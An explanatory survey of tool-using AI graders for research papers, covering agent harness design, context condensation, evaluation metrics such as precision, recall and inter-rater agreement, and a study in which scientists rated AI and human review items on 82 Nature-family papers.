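# AI graders that read research papers with tools: files, figures, code and web search

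## What changes when a grader can open files instead of reading a pasted text

A grader is an AI system that judges a research paper by writing criticisms, giving a score or both. The first graders built on large language models received a paper as text pasted into a prompt. Newer ones can open the files that authors submit, view the figures, run the code and search the web. This lets them check more of a paper's claims, because many are about things outside its text, such as a program, a dataset or the earlier literature.

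The human practice behind this is peer review, in which a journal or conference asks researchers in the field to criticise a manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. Many authors put their manuscript on a public server without waiting for review, and a manuscript shared this way is called a preprint. The published version has been revised after review and sometimes comes with the reviewers' reports. A grader tested on the published version therefore reads a text that reviewers have already helped to improve. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by taking the pre-review versions of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals from the preprint server Research Square.

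### Grading from the text alone

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, built a typical early grader on OpenAI's GPT-4. A program extracted the title, abstract, captions and main text from the PDF, but not the figures, and combined this text with a set of instructions. The model returned its feedback in a single pass. The main constraint was the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-4's window held 8,192 tokens for prompt and answer together, so GPT-4 received only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper. That was about half of an average paper from the Nature family, which ran to 12,444 tokens.

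Even so, GPT-4's comments on Nature-family papers overlapped with an individual human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other (30.85% against 28.58%). The comments were also specific to each paper, since the overlap fell to 0.43% when the researchers swapped feedback between papers from the same journal and subject area. On machine-learning papers, however, GPT-4 raised novelty about a tenth as often as human reviewers did and asked for experiments on more datasets about twice as often. The lack of tools may explain part of this pattern, because judging novelty takes knowledge of other papers, while a model can ask for another dataset without checking anything. Liang and colleagues named tools and image-reading models as next steps. Systems from 2024 such as MARG and AgentReview divided the work among several instances of a model, but *PaperDoctor*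 (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists them as still handling neither figures nor code.

Models that read only a paper's text can score it too generously. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) gave full papers, but no tools, to nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models' average scores were between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10, while human medians ranged from 3 to 7. The models missed by about a point or less on papers that people had rated 7 or higher, and by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers rated 3 or lower. A program that scored every paper 8 would produce much the same pattern, so the small error on highly rated papers is weak evidence of good judgment. The study included no closed commercial models, so the size of the inflation may differ for them.

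Paper length is no longer the obstacle it was in 2023. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) gives context windows of 1,047,576 tokens for GPT-4.1 and 400,000 for GPT-5.0, each large enough for any of the 536 papers in that review. A model can now read a whole paper as pasted text, but it can't check from that text whether the code does what the authors describe.

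### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, provides a description of the available tools. When the model writes a request in the right format (a tool call), the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record of the work so far. The model then receives the updated record and writes either another call or its final review. Commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they cannot affect other systems.

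Kim and colleagues reproduce a grader's criticism of a manuscript about simulating molecules. The method in the manuscript repeatedly solves a matrix equation. From the main text, the grader could only suspect that the matrix could become close to singular, a condition in which the equation has no stable solution, because the set of training states grows as the simulation runs. In the source code, it found that the matrix goes to a standard routine with no safeguard. A small test with a singular matrix crashed, and the online documentation for SciPy, the library that supplies the routine, includes a warning about this kind of failure.

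The context window still matters, because every file an agent opens and every result it gets back takes up room in the record. Lin and colleagues judged it infeasible to give a single model a paper and its whole codebase. Their grader, PaperDoctor, which gives authors feedback before they submit, first splits the submission into sections of text, page images, indexed code files and a bibliography. Each later check loads only the piece it needs. If the record still outgrows the window, the harness may replace earlier parts with a summary (context condensation), which can lose details. Kim and colleagues blame this for criticisms in which a grader said something was missing when the paper included it.

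The idea of giving a judge tools came from the evaluation of coding agents. Developers were already using language models to rate other models' output, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced the single prompt with an agent that inspects the files a coding agent leaves behind, and tested it on 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements. They added its components one at a time while it judged the work of OpenHands, a coding agent. With no added components, the model agreed with the consensus of three human experts on whether requirements were met 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 76% with a map of the project's files, to 82% with the ability to read them, and to 90% with a component that located the relevant file. Adding a memory of earlier judgments made the judge worse, because one error led to others. The requirements could be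 checked by inspecting files, for instance whether a program had saved its images in a certain folder at a certain resolution. The gain may not extend to judging whether a scientific result matters.

By 2026 the idea had its own survey literature. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, described the change in January as a move from judging how correct an answer looks to checking it by execution. In the November revision, You and colleagues define a judge with a fixed context as

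$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the work under evaluation, $C$ the material supplied with it and $\hat{y}$ the verdict. For an agentic judge they write down the loop step by step.

The state $s_t$ holds the work and everything found so far. A policy $\pi$ selects an action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, such as opening a file. The action returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$, and an update rule $u$ adds it to the state, $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. After the last step $T$, the judge forms its verdict from the final state, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. A judge qualifies as agentic only if at least one step obtains evidence, verifies something specific or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check. Polling a model several times and taking a vote does not qualify. You et al. also compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, although those benchmarks mostly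 measure agreement with people's preferences and largely don't test how well a judge finds evidence.

### What lies outside the text

The 82 submissions that Kim and colleagues collected give an idea of how much a pasted text leaves out. The main manuscript averaged 8,820 words. Of the submissions, 83% included supplementary material, 76% included separate figure files and 74% included source code. The median submission had 18 code files, but a few very large repositories, the largest with 8,285, raised the mean to 297. These shares are probably not typical of science at large, because 73 of the papers appeared in *Nature Communications* and the researchers took only papers with public reviews and a public pre-review version.

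A paper's artifacts are its code, data, logs, figure files and supplements. A manuscript-only grader can read the paper but not its code, data or logs, even if it can search the web. An artifact-aware grader can also inspect the artifacts. Some agents are manuscript-only graders, such as the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public service that works from the paper alone.

The table below shows which claims a grader can check with each form of access. The examples for code reading and web search are findings Lin and colleagues report from real papers; the rest are hypothetical.

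| Form of access | What the grader can check | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether parts of the paper contradict each other and whether a derivation follows | A term disappears between two equations with no stated assumption | Whether the authors did what they describe |
| Figures as images | Whether a plot matches its caption and the text | The caption names three curves and the plot has two | Whether the plotted data are right |
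| Code, read | Whether the authors implemented the method as described | The paper gives a replay step every 10 training steps; the default configuration sets the interval to 1 | Whether the authors ran that configuration |
| Code, run | Whether a reported number comes out | The paper reports 78.4% accuracy and a rerun gives 71.2% | Whether the gap comes from the paper or from the rerun |
| Web search | Whether a result is new and whether a citation exists and is accurate | A reference dates GPT-4.5 to 2024; OpenAI released it in February 2025 | Whether an empty search means that nothing exists |

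Running code is the most direct of these checks and the hardest to complete. Lin and colleagues tried it with a system called PaperDoctor on 40 papers that came with code and data. On average, PaperDoctor extracted about 44 experimental claims per paper and turned 14.5 of them into plans for a rerun. Only 7.7 of those plans reached the point of executing a command. The most common obstacle was a repository without enough information to run the experiment. Of the plans that ran, 38.5% passed, confirming about three claims per paper. The pass rate was 48.9% for reruns of a statistical analysis and 11.3% for reruns that required training a model. PaperDoctor labels both crashed runs and mismatched numbers as "error", so a failed rerun is weak evidence against the paper.

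More access also changes what a grader writes about. On the same 40 papers, 11.5% of PaperDoctor's findings concerned the code and 12.5% the outside literature, while the two subjects together made up 10% of the human referees' findings. It is less clear whether the code findings were right. In a separate study, 25 graduate students judged 1,299 of the system's findings on their own drafts and accepted 70.6% as real problems, but Lin and colleagues left out code checks because the code behind unfinished papers was too uneven. The students accepted figure findings least often, at 42%, partly because vision models still misread dense panels and partly because much of figure design is the author's choice.

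### Verdicts, scores and criticisms

An editor might ask a grader for a verdict (accept or reject), a score on a scale, or individual criticisms. Kim and colleagues use "review item" to mean one criticism of one aspect of a paper. Verdicts are the easiest to test because conferences record thousands of them, and many developers have measured their graders by agreement with the human decision. That only works if the human decision is stable, and two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, suggest that it is not very stable.

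In 2014 the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of what the other accepted. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

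The 2021 committees agreed with each other on 77% of papers. Each accepted only about 23%, so a program that rejected every paper would also have agreed with either committee about 77% of the time. Someone testing a grader therefore can't use raw agreement with verdicts to distinguish that program from a second panel of experts.

Some of the disagreement is harmless. In 48% of the survey responses that Beygelzimer and colleagues collected about the disputed papers, committee members called the paper a borderline case that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious fault that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work. A grader with tools might find such faults too, but a test based on verdicts would count the discovery against it whenever the reference committee had missed the fault. Nobody has measured this disagreement directly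 since 2021. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to estimate disagreement at 20% to 25% for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend.

Scores contain more information than verdicts and share the same noise. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each 2014 score as

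$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij},$$

where $f_i$ is the part of paper $i$'s score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is reviewer $j$'s general leniency or severity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. With leniency removed, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variance (1.28 and 1.27). Among accepted papers, the scores had no significant correlation with later citations.

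A more consistent grader would not necessarily be a better one. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. The same caution applies to *APRES* (2026), in which committees of language models disagreed with each other less than the NeurIPS committees had. The difference was largest when the models came from the same family, and such models may simply make the same mistakes.

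Individual criticisms avoid part of this trouble, since a person can check each one against the paper. The usual measures for them are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the grader's criticisms that are right. Recall is the share of the known faults that the grader found. With $TP$ for correct criticisms, $FP$ for wrong ones and $FN$ for faults the grader missed,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

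A grader can reach 100% precision with very low recall by raising one safe objection, or 100% recall with very low precision by objecting to everything. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only when both are high. Liang and colleagues used these measures to check the program that paired GPT-4's comments with human ones. The program had a precision of 0.777 and a recall of 0.878, which gives an F1 of 0.824.

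Recall depends on who drew up the list of faults. If researchers planted the errors themselves, they know what there is to find. If the list comes from human reviews, it is incomplete. The overlap between two reviewers of a Nature-family paper is under 30%, so a second expert would also score low against such a list. Kim and colleagues partly solve this problem in their benchmark by using the human list only for recall. They count a criticism towards precision if it is correct, significant and well supported, whether or not a human reviewer raised it.

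## How the harness is built: files, figures, code, search and memory

Two graders that run on the same language model can have very different access to a paper, because the harness determines which files the model can open, whether it receives figures as images, and how much of its earlier work it can still access when it writes the review. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from developers' descriptions of their own systems. These descriptions are good evidence of what the developers built, but they don't show that a particular part improved the reviews, which would take a comparison with that part removed.

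In *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared whole harnesses for software engineering. They ran two models in the old and redesigned versions of one harness on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent resolves reported problems in code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 64.6% to 72.8%. The developers attribute the gain to the new version's support for extended thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.0% in both versions. Since the redesign helped only one of the two models, the effect of a harness is hard to predict from its design.

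### A documented harness

Kim and colleagues published the settings, tools and full prompt of the harness behind their study of Nature-family papers. They built it with the OpenHands Software Agent SDK and ran three models in it, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each agent worked alone on a folder that held one submission. The folder contained the main text as a Markdown file, a directory of figure images, a file listing their captions, and separate directories for any supplements and code.

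The agent had four tools: a terminal for running shell commands and programs, a file editor for reading files and writing its review, a task tracker for keeping a plan and ticking off finished steps, and the web search service Tavily for finding literature. The search results excluded the publisher's domains.

The SDK checks each tool call's arguments against the tool's specification and runs only well-formed requests. Error messages go back to the model just as other results do, so when a paper's code crashes, the grader receives the error as text that it can investigate and report.

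The SDK runs commands in a sandbox only if the developer asks for one. The earlier version of OpenHands ran every tool call in an isolated container, but Wang and colleagues found that sometimes the agent kept running after its container crashed, or the container kept running after the agent crashed, which corrupted the session. They made isolation optional, and by default the agent and its tools now run together on the host machine. Kim and colleagues do not list a sandbox among their agent settings. A developer whose grader runs code from strangers has good reason to turn one on.

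In the study, an agent could go through the loop up to 5,000 times, and each request to the model could take up to ten minutes. The researchers gave all three models nominally identical settings, but the SDK silently drops any setting that a provider doesn't support, so the thinking budget of 200,000 tokens reached only Anthropic's model. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1.0 and had each model review each paper only once, so their results can't show how much a grader's reviews of the same paper would vary between runs.

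### The order of work

Every agent received the same prompt, which sets out the work as a checklist. The agent reads the text, supplements and images and lists possible criticisms. It then goes through the code, runs it if possible, and may write its own code to test a claim. Next it plans its searches, reads the papers it finds and revises the list. Before writing the review, it must confirm that each criticism is correct and significant, a step that Kim and colleagues marked as very important.

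The agent has the list before it reads the code, so it has some idea of what to look for, which helps in a repository with hundreds of files. But it may stop looking once it finds something that fits what it already suspects. The main protection against this is the final check, which the same model carries out.

A review contains zero to five criticisms. The agent ranks them using six criteria from the Nature journals, with validity first and clarity last. Each criticism is a claim followed by exact quotations as evidence, each with a comment of five to seven sentences. Many of the criticisms are quick to check because an editor can look up the quoted sentences.

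The template has places for quotations from the paper, the code and the literature, but none for what the agent saw in a figure or the output of a program it ran. The agent can only describe these in a comment. When it complains that something is missing, it also has no sentence to quote, so it has to quote a related passage, and the reader has to trust that it searched the rest of the submission.

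The prompt also calls for a concise review but sets a minimum length for each comment. It requires at least five references, even if the review's only objection is to a faulty proof. An agent that follows this rule will search the literature even when its criticisms don't depend on it.

### Where each kind of material can fail

The Markdown text comes from a conversion that can introduce recognition errors, such as a lost minus sign or a misread subscript. Kim and colleagues warn the agent not to blame the authors for such errors, but the agent often can't distinguish them from real ones. The folder layout in the prompt does not include the original PDF of the main text, and the search tool withholds results from the preprint server where the manuscript appeared. The agent may therefore excuse a genuine mistake in a formula if it heeds the warning, or report a mistake the authors never made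 if it ignores the warning. The code sometimes resolves the question, since a program with the correct sign suggests that only the printed formula is wrong.

A model can judge a plot only if the harness sends it the image, not just a file name and caption. According to OpenHands' *FAQ*, when the agent uses the file editor to open an image in a common format such as PNG or JPEG, the SDK automatically encodes it and passes it to the model. The figures in the study were PNG files and all three models accept images, so the models could probably view them. But the FAQ is undated and describes the SDK in general, so it may not apply to version 1.1.0, which the study used.

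Even when the agent can view a figure this way, it could read only the caption file and still write a plausible comment about the plot. Printing an image file in the terminal does not show the model the picture. If a supplementary figure is inside a PDF or saved as a TIFF, the agent has to convert it first, because the file editor does not pass those formats on as images. The SDK also has a setting that filters out all images to save money, even for models that can process them. A finished review does not show whether the grader looked at a figure, so anyone who wants to know has to check the log of its tool calls.

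Code often needs repairs before it will run. The study's agents were told to start with the README file, install missing libraries, download the necessary data and then try the program. They were also told not to run code that is non-executable or needs too many resources. Both instructions apply to code that fails at first, so the agent has to decide when to stop trying. Each repair also weakens the test, because if the agent swaps in a newer version of a library or a smaller dataset and gets a different number, the repair may be the cause. Writing a short test of one function avoids many of these problems but checks much less of the paper.

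When searching the literature, the agent was supposed to pick out the most relevant papers instead of working through the reference list. It could also use blog posts, news articles, datasets and code repositories, and it had to read what it retrieved. This makes sense for testing a claim of novelty, where the important paper may be one the authors never cited. It is less suited to finding false or inaccurate references, which requires going through the whole bibliography, as PaperDoctor does. A novelty check also depends on the agent's queries. If the agent doesn't know the term a neighbouring field uses for the same method, its search can find nothing even though the method is well known.

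### What condensation removes

In the OpenHands SDK, a component called the condenser handles context condensation. Kim and colleagues used the same model to write the condenser's summaries and the review. They set max_size, the length that triggers condensation, to 200 and keep_first, the number of opening entries to leave untouched, to 3.

Both settings count events, not tokens. A tool call is one event and its result is another, so 200 events correspond to roughly a hundred calls. As OpenHands documents the procedure, the condenser keeps the opening events and the most recent ones, summarises everything between them and leaves a record half as long as the maximum. With the study's settings this gives

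$$\underbrace{3}_{\text{opening events}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{summary}} + \underbrace{96}_{\text{latest events}} = 100.$$

When the record reaches 201 events, the condenser replaces 102 of them, about 51 calls and their results, with a single summary. It runs again after another 101 events. The old summary is now in the middle of the record, so the condenser summarises it along with the newer material. For an agent that used 500 of its 5,000 rounds, the condenser would run about eight times.

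The condenser also runs when a request is too long for the model's context window. This matters more for models with smaller windows, and the three windows differed greatly in size. The last column of the table divides each window by the 200-event limit, which gives the average event length above which the window fills before the limit is reached.

| Model | Input window (tokens) | Longest output (tokens) | Average tokens per event that fill the window at 200 events |
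|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | 5,250 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 5,243 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 64,000 | 1,000 |

Claude Opus 4.5 could therefore lose material well before 200 events if it opened a few long supplements or code files. Any comparison of the three graders includes this difference in memory. Even with its large window, GPT-5.2 would lose the middle of its record after 200 short events, though most of that window would still be empty. To prevent that, the researchers would have had to raise the event limit too.

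The three protected events are the system prompt, the task and the first tool output. An agent usually reads the manuscript soon after that, so the paper's text is among the first things the summary replaces. The summary is text, so a figure the agent opened early survives only as a description. Nothing is permanently lost, because the files stay in the folder and the SDK keeps the complete event log, but the agent has to decide to open the file again. It has a reason to do so when it needs an exact quotation. If the summary leaves out a control experiment, however, the agent may conclude without checking that the authors never did one.

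Wang and colleagues cite a result in which the condenser cut the cost of running agents by up to half with no loss of performance. Their own tests of the SDK cover software tasks and information gathering, where mistakes are often noticed. A coding agent that forgets a detail may fail a test and go back, but a grader that wrongly reports something as missing gets no such signal. Reviews may also be longer than coding runs, which averaged 92 events in a sample of 433. A run of average length would not have reached the study's limit, though the longest had 358 events.

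Condensation can also fail because of ordinary software bugs. When Wang and colleagues released the redesigned harness to users, the harness itself caused 29.7 errors per 1,000 conversations over 15 days. Most came from a condenser bug that appeared with extended thinking, and the developers have since fixed the bug.

### One criticism from start to finish

The criticism about simulating molecules, described earlier, shows how the tools work together. Kim and colleagues print the finished criticism and not the calls behind it, so the steps have to be inferred from its evidence. The manuscript presents a way to simulate the motion of atoms with fewer expensive quantum calculations. It expresses the state of a molecule as a combination of states already computed for a set of training geometries, and finds the right combination by solving

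$$H c = E\, S c.$$

Here $c$ contains the weights of the training states, $E$ is the energy, $H$ describes the energies of the training states and the coupling between them, and $S$ describes how much they overlap. This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. The grader first quotes the paper's statement that the problem is solved in closed form.

The grader's concern was with $S$. With only two training states and an overlap of $s$ between them,

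$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-s^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -s \\ -s & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Solving the equation in effect means dividing by $1-s^2$. If the two states are almost the same, say $s = 0.999999$, that division can magnify small errors about 500,000 times. At $s = 1$, $S$ is singular, so it has no inverse. According to the grader, similar geometries would bring $S$ closer to being singular as the training set grew. The manuscript mentions no precaution, such as discarding the combinations of states that cause the problem.

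A reader could work this out from the text alone, but the authors might have taken precautions in the code without mentioning them. The grader's second quotation is the line `eigh(H, S)`, which calls a SciPy routine to do the computation. The program passes $S$ to the routine unchanged, without measuring how close it is to singular, and has no fallback if the routine fails.

The grader then reproduced the call with a singular matrix, and SciPy raised an error. The two-state matrix above with $s = 1$ is enough to cause this failure. Finally, the grader quoted SciPy's documentation, which lists this error for matrices that are not positive definite, including singular ones. The quoted passage also warns that matrices lacking the required symmetry give wrong results without any error, but this doesn't apply here because an overlap matrix has that symmetry by construction.

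Together, these steps establish that the code has no safeguard and stops if $S$ becomes singular, but not that $S$ came close to singular in any simulation the authors ran. The grader chose the matrix for its test, and the quoted evidence doesn't examine how the method selects new geometries, which determines whether similar ones accumulate. The test also leaves out the more worrying case, in which $S$ is nearly singular and the program returns inaccurate numbers without stopping. Settling the question would require computing $S$ along the authors' own trajectories. The grader reasonably asked the authors to do roughly that or add a safeguard, but its main claim, that the method can fail unpredictably in use, goes further than its evidence.

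The test run appears only in the grader's comments. The criticism includes neither the script nor the error output, so an editor who wants to confirm the crash has to repeat the run or find it in the event log.

### Other designs

Some developers have replaced the growing record with something more orderly. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, built a grader that keeps a structured log as it reads. At each step the model receives

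$$s_t = (C_t, L_t, \mathcal{P}),$$

where $C_t$ is the passage it has just opened, $L_t$ the log and $\mathcal{P}$ the paper's title and table of contents. Earlier passages are gone unless the agent opens them again. This is a harsher form of forgetting than condensation, since it happens at every step, but the agent knows in advance that only its notes will survive.

The log has three kinds of entry: claims, questions and notes. Claims are assertions from the paper, which the agent marks as still to be verified, supported, weak or invalid. Questions stay open until the agent has answered them in part or in full. Notes hold other findings. Each entry records the section it came from and its later changes. In one example, a paper's introduction claims robustness across domains. The agent logs this as a claim, finds only one domain in the experiments and records the gap. The harness rejects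 any strength or weakness in the final review that cites no log entry or cites one that doesn't exist.

In a human audit of these citations, 98.3% of the points in the reviews were supported by the log entries they cited, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the manuscript. Most of the errors therefore entered while the agent was reading the paper, and checking the review against the log alone would miss them. For example, if the agent misreads a table and logs the wrong number, a criticism based on that number counts as supported even though it is wrong.

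Neither figure gives the share of criticisms that rest on sound evidence. One of the example points cites three entries. If every point did, and errors were independent, only about two thirds of points would rest entirely on faithful entries ($0.872^3 \approx 0.66$). The share would be higher if the errors were concentrated in a few reviews. A faithful entry can also be incomplete, since the agent may copy a claim correctly but never read the paragraph that qualifies it.

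Fang and colleagues also provide some evidence that the design helps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use the log and compared it with their own version of an earlier system, ReviewRL, trained with the same base model, training stages and reward functions. On 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, ProReviewer averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ReviewRL averaged 0.49. Most of that score came from language models' ratings of how specific, deep, useful and well justified the reviews were, so it is weaker evidence about whether the criticisms were correct. ProReviewer is also a manuscript-only grader. Its developers left out web search to test the log by itself, and it does not run code.

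A harness can also divide the reading among several agents. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Layered Review, a system in which one agent reads the main text, another reads the appendix, and a final agent turns their findings into a review, with an optional literature review alongside. Separating the reading keeps a long appendix from crowding the main text out of a shared context window. However, the final agent can notice a conflict between a number in the main text and a table in the appendix only if the other agents have passed both on. The system works from the original PDF, which avoids the errors of a separately prepared Markdown file, but it still has to extract the text and figures from the pages.

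The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gives the model less freedom. It takes every paper through the same stages in the same order, including a literature search. It still counts as agentic under the definition You and colleagues proposed, because the search obtains new evidence. The fixed order makes costs easier to predict and ensures that the grader always searches the literature. But if a search result casts doubt on an equation, the grader can't go back to check the equation unless the developers included a step for that.

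The benchmarks AutoResearchEval and WeaveBench use agents as judges and restrict them in other ways. The AutoResearchEval judge has a shell but no network connection, and it starts a fresh session for every task so that one verdict doesn't influence the next. Without a network, the judge can't look up an answer, but it also can't install a missing library or consult documentation, as the grader did in the eigenvalue example. The WeaveBench judge opens images one at a time and sees only the ones it requests. To compare two plots, it needs the first to still be in its record when it opens the second.

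## Scientists rating each criticism: the study of 82 Nature-family papers

The criticism of the molecular simulation method was one of 2,960 review items that Kim and colleagues asked scientists to rate. Some came from the three AI graders and the rest from the journals' reviewers. The scientists applied the same criteria to both, so an AI grader could get credit for finding a fault that no human reviewer had noticed.

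### How the ratings worked

The researchers recruited 45 scientists from 25 institutions by cold email. About half were faculty members, and the others were research scientists, postdocs and PhD students. Each scientist took on papers they felt qualified to judge, and together they spent 469 hours on the 82 papers. For each paper, they received one review from each of three agents (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) and the first-round reports of up to three human reviewers. The agents' reviews already came as separate items, but the researchers had to split the human reports by hand, at bullet points or words such as "First" and "Second". About 1,040 items came from agents and about 1,920 from human reviewers.

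The scientists answered up to three questions about each item:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? The instructions were to answer no if there was any slight doubt.
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? Typos and matters of style count as marginal, and an item that is not significant would be better left out of the review.
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

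An item is "fully positive" if it is correct, significant at the highest level and well supported. Scientists rate the evidence only for items they judge to be correct and not trivial, so a grader can score very well on evidence even if many of its criticisms are wrong.

After rating the items, each scientist named the paper's best and worst human reviewers, who are the "top-rated" and "lowest-rated" humans in the results. The choice of top-rated reviewer partly reflects whose criticisms the scientist had just agreed with, which makes that reviewer a demanding comparison for the agents.

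The scientists could also tell which items came from an AI, because the questionnaire used labels such as "AI Reviewer 1" and the AI items had headings for the claim and the evidence, while the human ones were plain paragraphs. The format probably helped the agents' ratings on evidence, since their prompt required quotations and many human reviewers don't write that way.

### How far the scientists agreed

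For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated every item independently. The table shows how often the two scientists agreed, and two statistics that correct for chance agreement.

| Question | Items rated twice | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

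By the usual convention, a kappa of 0.28 is only fair agreement, while an AC1 of 0.82 is almost perfect. Yet both describe the same ratings. Each has the form

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate $p_e$.

On correctness, both scientists accepted 743 of the 908 items, both rejected 36, and they disagreed on 129. Taken together, 88.9% of their answers were "correct". Kappa assumes that two people guessing at random would still say "correct" that often, so they would agree most of the time. AC1 treats such a lopsided split as a sign that the raters were mostly not guessing, and expects little agreement by chance:

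$$p_e^{\kappa} = 0.889^2 + 0.111^2 \approx 0.803, \qquad p_e^{AC1} = 2 \times 0.889 \times 0.111 \approx 0.197.$$

Putting these into the formula gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.858 - 0.803}{1 - 0.803} \approx 0.28, \qquad AC1 = \frac{0.858 - 0.197}{1 - 0.197} \approx 0.82.$$

Kim and colleagues rely on AC1 because kappa is known to fall when one answer dominates. That is fair, but the low kappa still points to a weakness in the ratings. Of the 165 items that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 36. Random answers at the same rates would have produced about 11 shared rejections, so the scientists recognised some of the same errors, but one scientist's rejection is weak evidence that a particular criticism is wrong. Averages over hundreds of items are more reliable.

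### Fewer correct criticisms, more significant ones

The next table gives the average across papers, weighting each paper equally. Significance runs from 0 to 2 and covers only the correct items.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
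| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three agents were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but when they were right, the scientists considered their points more important. On balance, GPT-5.2 clearly did better than the top-rated human, leading by 11.6 points in fully positive items (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3) on the papers where both could be compared. The other two agents did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on this measure, and all three agents beat the lowest-rated human.

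The source of GPT-5.2's lead is easier to see by multiplying the share of items that were correct, the share of those that were significant, and the share of those with enough evidence. Pooled over all items instead of averaged by paper, this gives

$$\text{top-rated human: } 0.936 \times 0.535 \times 0.954 \approx 0.478,$$

$$\text{GPT-5.2: } 0.869 \times 0.677 \times 0.996 \approx 0.586.$$

If GPT-5.2 had matched the human's share of significant items, it would have scored about 0.46, slightly behind the human. Its lead therefore depends on the ratings of significance, which the scientists agreed on least.

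It also depends on the agents' limit of five items and their instructions to leave out minor points. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8 items per review, and one review had 72. The cap may well make a high percentage easier for the agents to reach, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for the AI. If a human lists four serious faults and six typos, at most 40% of that review can be fully positive, while a grader that lists only the four serious faults can reach 100%. Almost half of the top-rated humans' correct items were marginal or not significant.

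Top-rated humans produced more fully positive items than GPT-5.2 in absolute numbers, 544 against 259, or about 5.0 per review against 2.4. These totals count items twice when a paper had two raters. An author who wants a long list of useful corrections would do better with the human review, though an editor with time for only a few points might prefer the agent's.

Comparing whole reviews, the scientists judged that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human 48.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 32.1% and Gemini 3.0 Pro 30.3%. These figures include ties, so GPT-5.2 fell short of the best human review slightly more than half the time.

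Every paper in the study was eventually published, so the results don't show whether an agent can recognise a manuscript that no journal should accept. They also don't show how an agent behaves when there is little to criticise. The prompt allowed a review with no items, but no agent returned fewer than two.

### Overlap between reviewers

A second reviewer is useful partly because they notice different things. To measure how much reviewers differ, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare about 65,000 pairs of items on the same paper. Two items counted as similar if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels on 92.7% of the 164 pairs that people had labelled.

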